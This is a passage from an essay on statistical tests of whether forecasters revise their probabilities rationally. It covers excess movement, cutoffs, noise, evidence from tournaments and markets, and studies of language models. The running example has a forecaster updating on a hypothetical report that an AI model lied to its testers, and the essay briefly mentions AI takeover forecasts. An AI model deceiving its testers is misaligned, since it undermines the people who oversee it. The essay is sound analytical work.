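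This assumes that the gaps are unrelated to what she believed at the time. Often they are related, because people are more likely to write an essay or accept an interview when something has alarmed them. Wells quotes Christiano telling an audience in Toronto that the last three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people following the field closely. If a forecaster speaks up at such times and is silent when the worry fades, her record will include only the forecasts she made when she was most worried.

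Augenblick and Rabin note that even this does no harm over the whole stream as long as someone appends the outcome. Suppose no one does, and in the earlier example of the company that might report a lying model, Nora publishes her new number only if it has risen. In the 24% of futures with a report, the public record rises from 10% to 25%, an excess of 0.12. In the other 76%, her belief falls to about 5.3% but the record stays at 10%. The average excess is 0.24 × 0.12 = 0.029, although every belief she held was correct.

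The outcome adds a final step to the record. If she published the 25%, that step goes from 25% to the truth and adds no excess on average, because 25% was the correct probability. If she kept quiet, it goes straight from 10% to the truth. The catastrophe happens in only 5.3% of those futures, so the average excess of the step is −0.8 × (0.10 − 0.053) ≈ −0.038. Multiplied by the 76% chance of silence, this comes to −0.029, which cancels the average excess from the published step to 25%.

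This correction is missing for AI catastrophe. Nora's question stays open until 2100 unless the catastrophe happens first, and then there may be no one left to complete her record. Until then, selective reporting can create excess movement in the record of a perfectly rational forecaster who stays below 50%, and a critic can't remove it by collecting more of the same statements. Answers to a survey that asks on a fixed date each year are much safer to use, and so are forecasts with near deadlines. If neither is available, the critic can ask the forecaster what they believed in the years when they published nothing, though their memory will be much less reliable than a dated number.

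### Noise and rounding

People also misstate their beliefs. Suppose Nora's belief is rational, but each number she publishes includes a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to her other errors and her beliefs. Each published change contains two errors, one from the old number and one from the new. If the errors always have the same variance, Augenblick and Rabin show that they add twice that variance to the expected excess movement at each step. These additions don't cancel out, so their total grows with the number of reports.

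They simulated how much noise in the published numbers matters for a forecaster who starts at 50%, receives twenty signals that are each right three times in four, and then learns the truth. They measured the noise by the width of the range that contains 95% of the published numbers when the true belief is 50%. Normalized excess movement rises from 1 to 1.006 with a width of 5 points, to 1.022 with 10 points, and to 1.084 with 20 points, where a true belief of 50% is usually published as a number between 40% and 60%. The noise therefore has to be very large to matter in such a record.

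In 2023 Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and he told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. If those three answers were typical, his numbers would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, and each step between two statements would add about 0.036 of excess movement. Seven such steps would add 0.25, as much as the whole uncertainty of a forecast at 50%. Noise of about this size seems quite believable for a question as vague as the future of humanity. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that it could explain the 20% excess in their forecasting data, but they dismiss it as implausibly large.

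Whether to subtract the movement due to noise depends on where the noise comes from. If Nora's belief is steady and she reports it carelessly, the excess isn't evidence about her reasoning. But if her belief itself changes by that much from day to day without any news, Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may be right to count the movement against her.

Rounding has a milder but less predictable effect. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest 1%, 2% or 5% leaves the normalized figure within 0.002 of 1, and rounding to the nearest 10% raises it to 1.094. With 5% rounding and signals of different accuracy, the figure ranges from 0.986 to 1.050, so we can't tell in advance whether rounding will raise or lower it for a given record. The risk is greatest when a belief stays near the boundary between two round numbers. If Nora's belief hovers around 12.5% and she alternates between publishing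 10% and 15%, each move up and back adds 0.005 of excess movement, which is negligible over a few years but not over a hundred reports.

Some misreporting is deliberate. Years before his own numbers attracted attention, Christiano (2018) argued in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* that people who want to look reliable have a reason to stay close to their earlier estimates. His example is Bob, who gave a recession a 75% chance in January but believes 50% in February. If Bob sticks to 75%, he may still end up looking clever, but if he drops to 50%, he gives up the credit for his first forecast. Suppose he compromises and lowers his forecast five points at a time. This produces 0.075 of excess movement, whereas an honest drop straight to 50% would have produced 0.125, so a public record can make a forecaster look steadier than they are.

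## How much movement is too much for one person

No amount of movement is strictly impossible for a rational forecaster. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2023) proves that any sequence of forecasts, followed by any outcome, could come from a rational forecaster who received the right news in the right order, as long as the forecasts never rule anything out completely. If Nora's forecast alternated between 1% and 99% from one January to the next, a critic could call her record extremely unlikely for a rational forecaster, but not impossible.

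The test therefore has to rely on how rare a record would be among rational forecasters. By the usual convention in statistics, a critic rejects the idea that a forecaster is rational if at most 5% of rational forecasters would produce a record so extreme. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a single jump from 5% to 100% is enough for rejection, because a rational person at 5% has only a 5% chance of ever reaching 100%. They want the same strength of evidence from many smaller changes, none of which is surprising by itself.

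### Cutoffs for a single stream

A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25 by the time the question resolves. Movement is never negative, so if more than 5% of such forecasters had a movement above 5, they alone would raise the average above 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. A movement of 5 is therefore a valid 5% cutoff. This argument, known as Markov's inequality, always puts the cutoff at twenty times the starting uncertainty. For a forecaster who starts at 10%, the cutoff is 20 × 0.09 = 1.8.

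Markov's inequality uses only the average, and Augenblick and Rabin get lower cutoffs by also limiting how widely movement can vary. Write u₀ for the starting uncertainty. They show that the variance of total movement is less than u₀(3/2 − u₀), by working out the average of the squared total. Squaring the total produces two kinds of terms:

- Each squared change multiplied by itself. No squared change exceeds 1, so multiplying it by itself can't make it larger, and these terms add at most u₀ on average.
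- Each squared change multiplied by the movement that comes after it, counted twice. Whatever has happened so far, the expected movement still to come equals the current uncertainty, which is at most 1/4. These terms add at most 2 × 1/4 × u₀ = u₀/2.

The average squared total is therefore at most 3u₀/2. Subtracting the square of the average, u₀², limits the variance to 3u₀/2 − u₀². By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, any quantity has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its average by √19 (about 4.36) standard deviations or more. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the standard deviation is at most 0.56, so the cutoff is 0.25 + 4.36 × 0.56 = 2.69. For one that starts at 10%, the cutoff is 1.64.

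A longer proof lowers the cutoff to 2.07. Augenblick and Rabin explain its logic with a simpler version that gives a cutoff of 4. At every point in a stream, the expected movement still to come is at most 0.25. At most an eighth of streams can therefore reach 2, because if an eighth of them moved by 2, the average would already be 0.25. One change adds at most 1 to movement, so a stream that ends above 4 must at some point have stood between 2 and 3, with more than 1 still to come. At most a quarter of the streams that reach 2 can move that much further, again because the expected movement still to come is at most 0.25. The chance of passing 4 is therefore at most 1/32, or about 3%.

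Augenblick and Rabin also searched numerically for the worst case, and they believe that the true cutoff from 50% is about 1.31, though they have not proved it. Large swings reach any of these cutoffs much sooner than small ones:

| Start | Method | 5% cutoff | 10-point changes needed | 30-point changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Markov | 5 | 500 | 56 |
| 50% | Chebyshev | 2.69 | 269 | 30 |
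| 50% | Longer proof | 2.07 | 207 | 23 |
| 50% | Numerical search | 1.31 | 131 | 15 |
| 10% | Markov | 1.8 | 180 | 20 |
| 10% | Chebyshev | 1.64 | 164 | 19 |

Nora's movement after three revisions is 0.1025. At that rate, she would need about 48 years to reach 1.64. Someone who starts at 50% and moves 20% more than they should has an expected movement of only 0.30, so a test of one stream will almost never detect the excess.

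The cutoffs are this high because they must hold for every pattern of news, including contrived ones where most of the movement occurs in a few histories. With more ordinary news, they could be much lower. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who receives a long series of signals that are each right three times in four. In that simulation, the 5% cutoff was about 0.65, and only 0.2% of streams reached 1.31. But a critic who uses 0.65 has to defend an assumption about the kind of news the forecaster received, and the test was meant to avoid such assumptions.

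### Checking an unfinished record

Movement never falls, so a stream that passes a cutoff today will still be above it when the question resolves. The chance of ever passing the cutoff therefore equals the chance of finishing above it. So the upper cutoffs also apply to questions that are still open, and a critic can recalculate after every new statement without raising the 5% risk of a false accusation.

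A critic who ran an ordinary significance test every month and stopped at the first significant result would accuse far more than 5% of rational forecasters. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), which applies similar mathematics to language models, notes that ordinary p-values require a sample size fixed in advance.

The running total of movement plus current uncertainty gives a slightly sharper version of the Markov cutoff. It relies on Ville's inequality, which *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) traces to a 1939 doctoral thesis and describes as extending Markov's inequality to all times at once. A martingale that can't go below zero has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. Nora's running total started at 0.09, so the cutoff is again 1.8, but she could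 reach it with only 1.55 of movement if her forecast was 50% at that point. By the same inequality, a rational forecaster has at most a 27% chance of ever reaching 3.7 times the starting value, as Nora has, so her record doesn't justify rejecting the hypothesis that she is rational.

Vovk describes this kind of test as a game. The forecaster names prices, and a sceptic who may not go into debt buys and sells tickets at those prices. If the sceptic becomes rich, the prices were probably bad. Suppose each ticket pays $100 if Nora's catastrophe happens, and the sceptic begins with $9. To reproduce her running total, he holds 1 − 2p tickets whenever her forecast is p, which is a bet that her forecast will move towards 50%. Above 50% this number is negative, so he sells tickets and buys them back later. At 10%, he buys 0.8 of a ticket for $8, and he sells it for $24 when her forecast reaches 30%,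 which leaves him with $25. He then buys 0.4 of a ticket and loses $6 when she drops to 15%, and he buys 0.7 of a ticket and gains $14 when she rises to 35%. He now has $33, which matches her running total of 0.33. If Nora's prices are fair, he has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning his $9 into $180.

The 5% applies to a forecaster the critic picked in advance. If the critic instead searches the records of a hundred rational forecasters for the one whose forecasts moved most, an average of as many as five could be above the cutoff.

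There is no matching cutoff for too little movement, since a rational forecaster waiting for a disaster that would come without warning may hardly move. A critic needs many resolved questions to judge whether a forecaster moves too little. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that 200 independent questions that start at 50% will have total movement between 14.6 and 85.4 with at least 95% probability. For 20 questions they find an upper cutoff of 16.2 but no lower one, and their formula gives a lower cutoff only above 100 questions.

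### How often a forecast should change

The cutoffs allow many small changes. Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a well-calibrated person who thinks about AI often enough should change their probability of doom by a percentage point in many weeks. He starts with a forecast that moves up or down one point at a time from 50%, which takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrived evenly and settled the question in ten years, the forecast would change four or five times a week.

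If a forecast moves in one-point steps, the expected number of steps until the question is settled is p(1 − p)/0.0001, which gives 1,600 steps from 20% and 99 steps from 1%. The commenter who supplied these two figures used the second to show that an average can mislead. From 1%, there is a 50% chance that the first step settles the question, and a few very long sequences account for most of the average.

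The same commenter objected that news about doom may not arrive in small pieces. Suppose someone gives doom a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning. Their forecast will fall by about a tenth of a point each week, and will move by more than a point only if the catastrophe happens. Another commenter expected long-range forecasts to be skewed in the same way, falling steadily as the deadline approaches but occasionally rising sharply. A third expected changes to come in bursts.

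Kwa replied that bursts don't rule out frequent small changes. Stock returns are bursty, yet the S&P 500 often moves 1% in a week and 10% only a couple of times a decade. He and a critic named Lawrence then agreed that some models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't, but that many weeks will still have one if large events account for less than half of the variance. They also advised against aiming for a particular number of updates.

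The equality between expected movement and expected uncertainty reduction can't settle the disagreement, because the same expected total can come from many small changes or a few large ones. A critic can't tell much from how often a forecast changes without also knowing how large the changes are.

One commenter concluded that they were updating too much because their probability of doom often moved five points within one to three weeks. A forecast that starts at 50% and moves in five-point steps should need about 100 changes on average to reach 0% or 100%, which is less than one a month over ten years. If the commenter changed their forecast every two weeks for ten years, they would make 260 changes, with a total movement of 0.65. About 5% of rational forecasters who move in five-point steps would need at least that many changes, so the commenter's suspicion is reasonable if news really does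 move their forecast five points at a time. Without that assumption, the cutoff for total movement is 1.31, which they would take about twenty years to reach.

### One history out of many

Excess movement is easier to misread than total movement because its expected value is zero, so a critic may treat any positive figure as a fault. Suppose Nora starts at 10% and, in each of the next two years, an AI company may report that a model lied to its testers. As before, the chance of a report each year is 60% if the catastrophe is coming and 20% if it is not. If both reports appear, she correctly applies a likelihood ratio of 3 twice and goes from 10% to 25% to 50%. Her movement is 0.0225 + 0.0625 = 0.085. Her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so her uncertainty reduction is −0.16 and her excess movement is 0.085 − (−0.16) = 0.245.

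| Reports | Belief stream | Chance | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both years | 10% → 25% → 50% | 7.2% | +0.245 |
| First year only | 10% → 25% → 14.3% | 16.8% | +0.066 |
| Second year only | 10% → 5.3% → 14.3% | 16.8% | +0.043 |
| Neither year | 10% → 5.3% → 2.7% | 59.2% | −0.061 |

The four figures average zero when weighted by their probabilities. But Nora experiences only one of these histories, and there is a 41% chance that her excess movement will be positive even though she has made no mistake. Anyone who starts well below 50% and becomes more worried will show positive excess movement for a while, whether or not the worry is justified.

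The excess can remain even after Nora learns the outcome. If she goes straight from 50% to 0% or 100%, the excess stays at 0.245, because a step that starts at 50% adds nothing to it. If she instead climbs to near certainty through further reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the excess falls to about 0.085.

Economists had a similar argument about Shiller's test of stock prices. Kleidon (1986), in *Variance Bounds Tests and Stock Price Valuation Models*, objected that the limit on how much prices can vary applies across the different histories an economy might have had. Shiller had measured how much they varied over time in the one history that happened.

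*The Time-Series Variance-Bound Fallacy* illustrates the objection with a company that has a single project and will pay its shareholders once, at a known date. The share price moves with news about the project. Suppose the payment turns out to be exactly what investors first expected. With perfect foresight, the price would have followed a smooth curve, so the actual price varied more. Shiller's comparison would therefore reject the actual price as irrational, even though it was rational at every date.

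Akdeniz, Altay Salih and Ok (2007), in *Are stock prices too volatile to be justified*, tested this on a model economy whose investors are rational by design. They simulated 1,000 histories of 100 years each, all from the same starting state. In the individual histories they plotted, the share price was more volatile than the price with perfect foresight, much as in Shiller's charts. When they compared prices across the histories, the share price stayed within the limit and was no more volatile than the price with perfect foresight.

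Kleidon's objection does not show that real stock prices were rational. Engel (2004), in *Some New Variance Bounds for Asset Prices*, agrees that a jagged price next to a smooth perfect-foresight price proves nothing, but notes that later tests designed to avoid the problems with Shiller's still found excess volatility in American stocks. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, adapted the movement test to beliefs inferred from option prices and found that these beliefs routinely exceeded its limits. The cutoffs for a single belief stream also withstand Kleidon's objection, because they are based on the maximum share of all possible rational histories that could contain so much movement.

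### Testing many questions together

If Nora has answered many questions, a critic can use a much stronger test. The critic takes all n dated changes from all her streams, calculates the mean x̄ and standard deviation s of their excess movements, and computes

Z = √n × x̄ / s.

If Nora is rational and the sample is large enough, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution by the central limit theorem, so it should fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. A large negative value would suggest too little movement, which a single stream cannot show.

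The number of changes alone doesn't show whether the sample is large enough. Suppose a candidate starts at 90% and makes no gaffe during a hundred-day campaign, so the forecast rises slightly every day. All hundred changes have a small negative excess of about the same size, so Z is below −100, and the test rejects a perfect forecaster with near certainty. The rare campaigns with a gaffe would have balanced these changes, but the sample contains none.

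Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend using the test only when total movement across all the streams is at least 3, far more than in the campaign without a gaffe. They chose this threshold after simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of possible belief changes. When total movement was at least 3, the test wrongly rejected rational forecasters less than 10% of the time in 97% of the mixtures, but it still did so too often in a few extreme mixtures even above 5. For resolved questions, the critic can instead require starting uncertainties that add up to at least 3, which takes 12 questions that start at 50% or 34 that start at 10%.

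Augenblick and Rabin also simulated how often the test detects particular mistakes. The simulated forecasters start at 50% and receive signals that are each right three times in four, so each signal has a likelihood ratio of 3 or 1/3. An overreacting forecaster raises this ratio to the power 1.2, which turns a 3 into about 3.7. An underreacting one raises it to the power 0.85. A forecaster with base-rate neglect, who gives too little weight to their earlier belief, raises their previous odds to the power 0.95 before applying the new evidence.

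| Forecaster | 10 streams | 30 streams | 100 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (false alarms) | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Overreaction | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Underreaction | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| Base-rate neglect | 9% | 25% | 70% |

This much overreaction produces roughly 20% more movement than expected, about the average excess in Augenblick and Rabin's forecasting data. With ten questions, the test detects it barely more often than it wrongly flags a rational forecaster. Even with a hundred, it misses the overreaction more than a third of the time. The best autocorrelation test they tried detected it only 14% of the time with a hundred streams of forecasts.

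False alarms are more common when the evidence is very strong. When signals were right 95% of the time, the test wrongly rejected 35% of rational forecasters with ten streams and 15% with thirty. Thirty questions that start at 50% have an expected total movement of 7.5, so meeting the rule of 3 does not guarantee an accurate test.

### Questions that share evidence

These detection rates assume independent streams, but one person's AI forecasts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose Nora answers thirty questions about AI capabilities, accidents and regulation. The release of one surprising model could change most of her answers on the same day. Each change still has an expected excess of zero, but the errors average out less than they would across unrelated questions. In the extreme case where all thirty questions are rewordings of one, treating them as independent makes Z about five and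 a half times too large.

If the excess movements of each pair of streams have a correlation of ρ, then n streams carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 30 streams are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones and 100 to about 4.8, and the total stays below 5 however many streams are added.

Choosing questions whose answers move in opposite directions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Nora gives 10% to a catastrophe and 90% to the survival of some safety regulation, and one piece of news moves them to 30% and 70%. Both forecasts move 20 points towards 50%, so both have an excess of 0.16. When something contradicts a forecaster's confident view of AI, many of their answers will move towards 50% at once.

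When Augenblick and Rabin analysed their forecasting data, they allowed for correlation within each forecaster and within each event. With only one forecaster, a critic can instead add up the excess movement across all of Nora's questions for each month and use the monthly sums as the observations in the Z test. Each sum has an expected value of zero given everything she knew at the start of the month, so the sums are uncorrelated over time even if all her questions respond to the same news. This makes the sample smaller, since five years of forecasts on thirty questions give only sixty observations. Errors in her published numbers can also reintroduce some correlation. Akke and colleagues point out that two consecutive changes share the error in the forecast between them.

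The running totals can also be added across questions. Their sum is a martingale that can't go below zero, however closely the questions are related. So for a rational forecaster, the sum has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. For twenty questions that start at 50%, that cutoff is 100, though it would be 16.2 if the questions were independent.

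## How much excess movement has been measured

A test of one forecaster will usually fail to detect 20% excess movement, but the same tendency is easy to see across thousands of people. Augenblick and Rabin looked for it in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2014. The organisers recruited volunteers through scientific and professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. The volunteers chose which world events to forecast, and the organisers encouraged them to keep their forecasts up to date. The organisers paid them for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

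The data contain 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 people about 291 events, counting the outcomes that Augenblick and Rabin added. The average volunteer covered 55 events and gave 119 probabilities, or about two per event. These are the data behind the normalized excess movement of 1.20 mentioned earlier. The excess was about four standard errors above zero, too much to put down to chance. (The ratios for the volunteers, for baseball and for betting as a whole are the same in the 2021 article. The other details here come from the 2019 draft.)

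The excess on a single question is small. The average stream moved by about 0.18, while uncertainty fell by about 0.15. One needless change of 12 percentage points, later reversed, would account for the difference.

### A personal trait

Excess movement was positive for 64% of the volunteers. That figure proves little by itself, because rational forecasters need not split evenly around zero.

Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. If forecasters were rational, their excess movement in the first half of a year would be uncorrelated with their excess movement in the second half, but Augenblick and Rabin found a correlation of 0.23. Among volunteers who gave more forecasts than average, the correlation was 0.71, so excess movement in the first half predicted about half of the variation between people in the second. The correlation is probably higher for these volunteers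 because luck averages out over more forecasts.

Bad luck in one half of the year would not repeat in the next, so the people with high figures in both halves must have been doing something differently. They may have been misreading evidence, but someone who habitually reports careless numbers or always starts out too confident would also have high figures in both halves.

Forecasters with good accuracy records also tend to keep them, according to a growing body of research cited in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021). If Nora had also forecast a few hundred elections and ceasefires, her excess movement on those would be some evidence of how much to expect in her AI forecasts. But the tournament had only questions that resolve within months, so it is unclear how well the trait carries over to one that stays open until 2100.

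### An algorithm, a market and a survey

Augenblick and Rabin applied the same test to two sources of probabilities that don't come from any one person's judgment.

| Source | Belief streams | Normalized excess movement |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters | About 187,000 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs baseball algorithm | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair betting market | 286,257 | 1.046 |
| Betfair without very small trades | Not stated | 1.012 |

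After every play, the baseball statistics website FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning. The estimate is the share of teams in similar situations that won over about the last ten years. In a 2008 game, one home run raised San Diego's chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. Over five seasons these forecasts moved about 7% less than they should have.

The algorithm has no emotions and can't forget a base rate the way a person does, so its failure needs another explanation. It may have failed because baseball changed. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the algorithm will stop at 90% and then make a final step to 100%, which is too little movement for the uncertainty it removes. If there were too few similar games to look up, the estimates would instead move too much, because they would jump around by chance.

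The algorithm also ignores how a game reached its current score. Suppose teams that lead 2–0 always win, while teams that lead 2–1 win 75% of the time. When a team's lead shrinks from 2–0 to 2–1, an algorithm that uses only the score will lower its forecast from 100% to 75%, although the team is still certain to win. Augenblick and Rabin point out that such an algorithm is well calibrated, since its 75% forecasts come true 75% of the time. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that a forecaster's changes of belief are rational.

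Betfair is a British exchange where people bet against one another, and its prices can be read as probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin used more than seven million prices from games in five sports, taking only the first trade in each minute. Movement was 4.6% too high. When they removed trades smaller than 1% of the average size, the excess fell to 1.2%, so most of it seems to have come from tiny bets that briefly disturbed the price. American football was still an exception, with movement 16% too high. Augenblick and Rabin take the overall result as a hint that a market may reduce the excess movement of the people who trade in it. If so, it is demanding to expect one person's forecasts to be as steady as a market's prices.

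*How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports a much larger ratio from a survey about wages. The survey questioned 2,459 Americans two or three times, four months apart. Each time, they gave probabilities for how much the best job offer of the next four months would pay. Movement was 5.18 times uncertainty reduction, and the paper's simulations suggest that misreporting alone would not produce so much. But this ratio is not comparable with the volunteers' 1.20. Each survey asked about a new four-month period, and a rational person may expect a different best offer in the spring than in the autumn, so the answers are not belief streams about fixed events. The calculation also leaves out the outcomes, which tends to raise the ratio.

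### Weak and strong evidence

An average of 1.20 could hide mistakes in both directions. In the version of their paper published in October 2024, Augenblick and colleagues argue that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They suggest that people often know which direction news should move their beliefs but are unsure how far. People therefore treat the news as closer to average strength than it is, which gives weak news too much weight and strong news too little.

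In their main experiment, 500 participants saw a card drawn from one of two equally likely decks and gave the probability that it came from each. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had the reverse. The experimenters varied the strength of the evidence by changing the mix of cards. For example, if 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck are spades, a spade has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise the probability of green from 50% to 60%.

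The switch came at about that strength. Participants moved too far when the cards were less informative and not far enough when they were more informative. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was, which is like moving from 50% to 52% when the right answer is 51%. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, and Augenblick and colleagues think this is because they didn't test such weak evidence. In the 21 papers covered by a major review, no comparable experiment with a single signal had used evidence weaker than the strength at which the switch came.

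A follow-up experiment in which the decks were not equally likely gave the same pattern. Participants also showed some base-rate neglect, but too little to explain the result.

Card decks are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to forecast imaginary professional games as the score changed, then compared their forecasts with estimates based on real games. A basket that gives a team the lead is weak evidence that the team will win if it comes in the first quarter, but strong evidence if it comes in the fourth. The fans overreacted early in the game and underreacted late, switching in the third quarter.

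The company's report about its lying model had a likelihood ratio of 3, which would put it well into the range where the participants underreacted. A minor benchmark result or a colleague's slightly gloomier essay would fall in the range where they overreacted. If Nora behaves like the participants, she will change her forecast too little after the rare report and too much after routine news. Doubling a small change roughly quadruples the movement it adds, so frequent overreactions to weak news can add up in her record even if none is noticeable.

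Whether people overreact to evidence depends on the kind of question they are answering, as well as on the strength of the evidence. In *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), participants underreacted to signals when they judged an underlying state of the world, but overreacted to the same signals when they revised forecasts of future outcomes. An example of a state in Nora's case is whether today's training methods make models deceptive. Her published number is instead a forecast of an outcome, whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and the experiments found overreaction in forecasts of this kind.

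### Far from resolution

To test the idea in real markets, Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until a question resolves as a proxy for the strength of the news. Today's news is usually weak evidence about the level of the stock market in three months but strong evidence about its level tomorrow. If people overreact to weak evidence, movement should exceed uncertainty reduction early on, and the difference should shrink or reverse as the question nears resolution.

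They found this pattern in about 260,000 sporting events on a betting market and in roughly twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They used the option prices to infer the market's probabilities for the future level of the index. Until a few weeks before an option expired, uncertainty fell very little each day, yet the probabilities kept moving back and forth. In the last two weeks, movement was equal to or below uncertainty reduction. Over the whole life of the options, movement was still too high.

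Nora's question may stay open until 2100. If her beliefs behave like these prices, she is at the stage when excess movement is most common. It is therefore reasonable to guess that many forecasters of distant AI events revise their forecasts too much, but three things weaken the comparison.

Beliefs may move differently on a question that lasts for months than on one that lasts for most of a century. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, not only their beliefs.

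Today's evidence can also be strong even when a question's deadline is distant. Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within a few years. If he is right about the timing, news from 2026 could be strong evidence about a question with a 2100 deadline, and large revisions now could be correct.

The third difference is that the theory assumes people know which outcome the news supports, as they do in a basketball game. But when a company reports that its model lied to testers, one forecaster may take it as evidence that AI is dangerous and another as evidence that testing works. Augenblick and colleagues exclude such cases from their predictions, and AI forecasting seems to have many of them.

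### Updating habits and accuracy

Excess movement appears to be related to accuracy. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2020, using forecasts from the same tournament project, that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less accurate forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large revisions.

Smaller updates reduce the excess movement that a mistake adds, though they don't lower a rational forecaster's expected movement. An unnecessary change of two percentage points, later reversed, adds 0.0008 of excess movement, while one of twenty points adds 0.08. Copying the habit of making small updates wouldn't necessarily make someone accurate, because the advantage of the people who made them came from better first forecasts, which left them less to correct.

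Across 1,374 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the pooled forecasts tended to be less accurate when excess movement had been higher in the second half of the question's life. The correlation between excess movement and the Brier score, which is higher for worse forecasts, was 0.26. For 33 questions about AI, it was 0.36.

Much of that correlation may come from how the two measures are calculated. These figures use the pooled forecasts without adding the outcome. A forecast that drifts back towards 50% gains excess movement and ends with a Brier score near 0.25, worse than the average of about 0.15. The same questions would look bad on both measures even if the drift was a correct response to confusing news.

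The Metaculus data also show that normalized excess movement can be misleading if it is averaged the wrong way. Across all 5,335 questions, resolved or not, average movement divided by average uncertainty reduction is about 1.25, and for the 199 AI questions it is about 1.5. Calculating the ratio for each question and then averaging the ratios gives −43 for the full set, because many questions have an uncertainty reduction near or below zero, which can make their ratios enormous and of either sign. A critic with several streams should always average movement and uncertainty reduction across the streams before dividing.

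### Language models

Researchers have also started to test language models this way, and the results depend on what the model is doing when its belief changes.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied models that reason at length about a question. They treated the answer a model leans towards at the start as its old belief and the answer at the end as its new one. A second model read the reasoning and turned both into probabilities. The researchers then fitted a line,

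change in belief = M × old belief + constant,

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. For a rational forecaster it should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. Excess movement usually has the opposite sign, because it is positive when beliefs drift back towards 50%.

The tests covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models had to forecast real events, judge contested opinions from an online debating forum and predict whether a conference would accept a paper. When they reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.103, a model that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% move about six points further apart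 after one step of reasoning.

Telling the models to think critically hardly reduced the average slope, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. In the forecasting task, combinations with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores.

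These models became more confident by reasoning further about the evidence they already had, mostly without receiving anything new. Akke and colleagues instead studied a situation in which new data arrive at every step.

The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, laboratory problems such as finding the best combination of ingredients and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments and received the results from a table of real measurements. A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated the probability the first model assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination. As a check, the researchers inferred the first model's beliefs from the experiments it chose.

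All five models overreacted to the data. Excess movement was positive at every step, and the slope in He and colleagues' test was negative. These results held whether the prompt named the chemicals, replaced the names with labels or disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and trees. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones, as if the first results had replaced most of the model's prior beliefs.

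Both results can be true. Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched without data but overreact to data they are given. They also cite experiments in which models, like people, overreact to weak signals in card-drawing tasks.

A third study, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026), showed small open models a news item about a Metaculus question and found that they changed their forecasts less than the Metaculus community had. This seems to conflict with the other findings, but the models could still have overreacted. The community's change reflected everything its members had learned between the opening of the question and the date of the article, while each model saw only a snippet of news. The community may also have changed its forecast too much.

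### Noise, and the advantage of running a model again

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the model that estimates its beliefs adds more errors. Random errors inflate excess movement by twice their variance at each step. Augenblick and Rabin used that formula only to calculate how much noise would explain their result. Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from the record and subtract its effect.

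The researchers correct for noise by comparing neighbouring changes in the forecast. If noise makes one forecast too high, the change before it will be too large and the change after it too small, so noise tends to give neighbouring changes opposite signs. For a rational forecaster, the average product of neighbouring changes equals minus the variance of the noise, and multiplying that product by −2 gives the excess movement that noise adds per step. The researchers tested the correction on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent with noisy reports. It reduced the agent's average excess movement from 0.024 per step to −0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero.

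The same arithmetic can be applied to Nora's record. Her changes were +0.20, −0.15 and +0.20, so both products of neighbouring changes are −0.03. Multiplying by −2 gives 0.06 per step, or 0.18 over three steps, which reduces her excess movement from 0.24 to 0.06. But two products are far too few for a reliable estimate. The correction also removes real overreactions that Nora reversed a year later, along with careless numbers.

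Researchers can avoid this problem with a model. They can give it the same evidence fifty times in separate conversations, measure how much its answers vary, and average them for a steadier estimate of its belief. They can also give it different evidence in new conversations to see how it behaves across many possible histories. Akke and colleagues ran each of their conditions 15 times. Nora's forecasts can't be rerun, so a critic has to estimate both her noise and her habits from a single record.

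## What repeated counting does to the record

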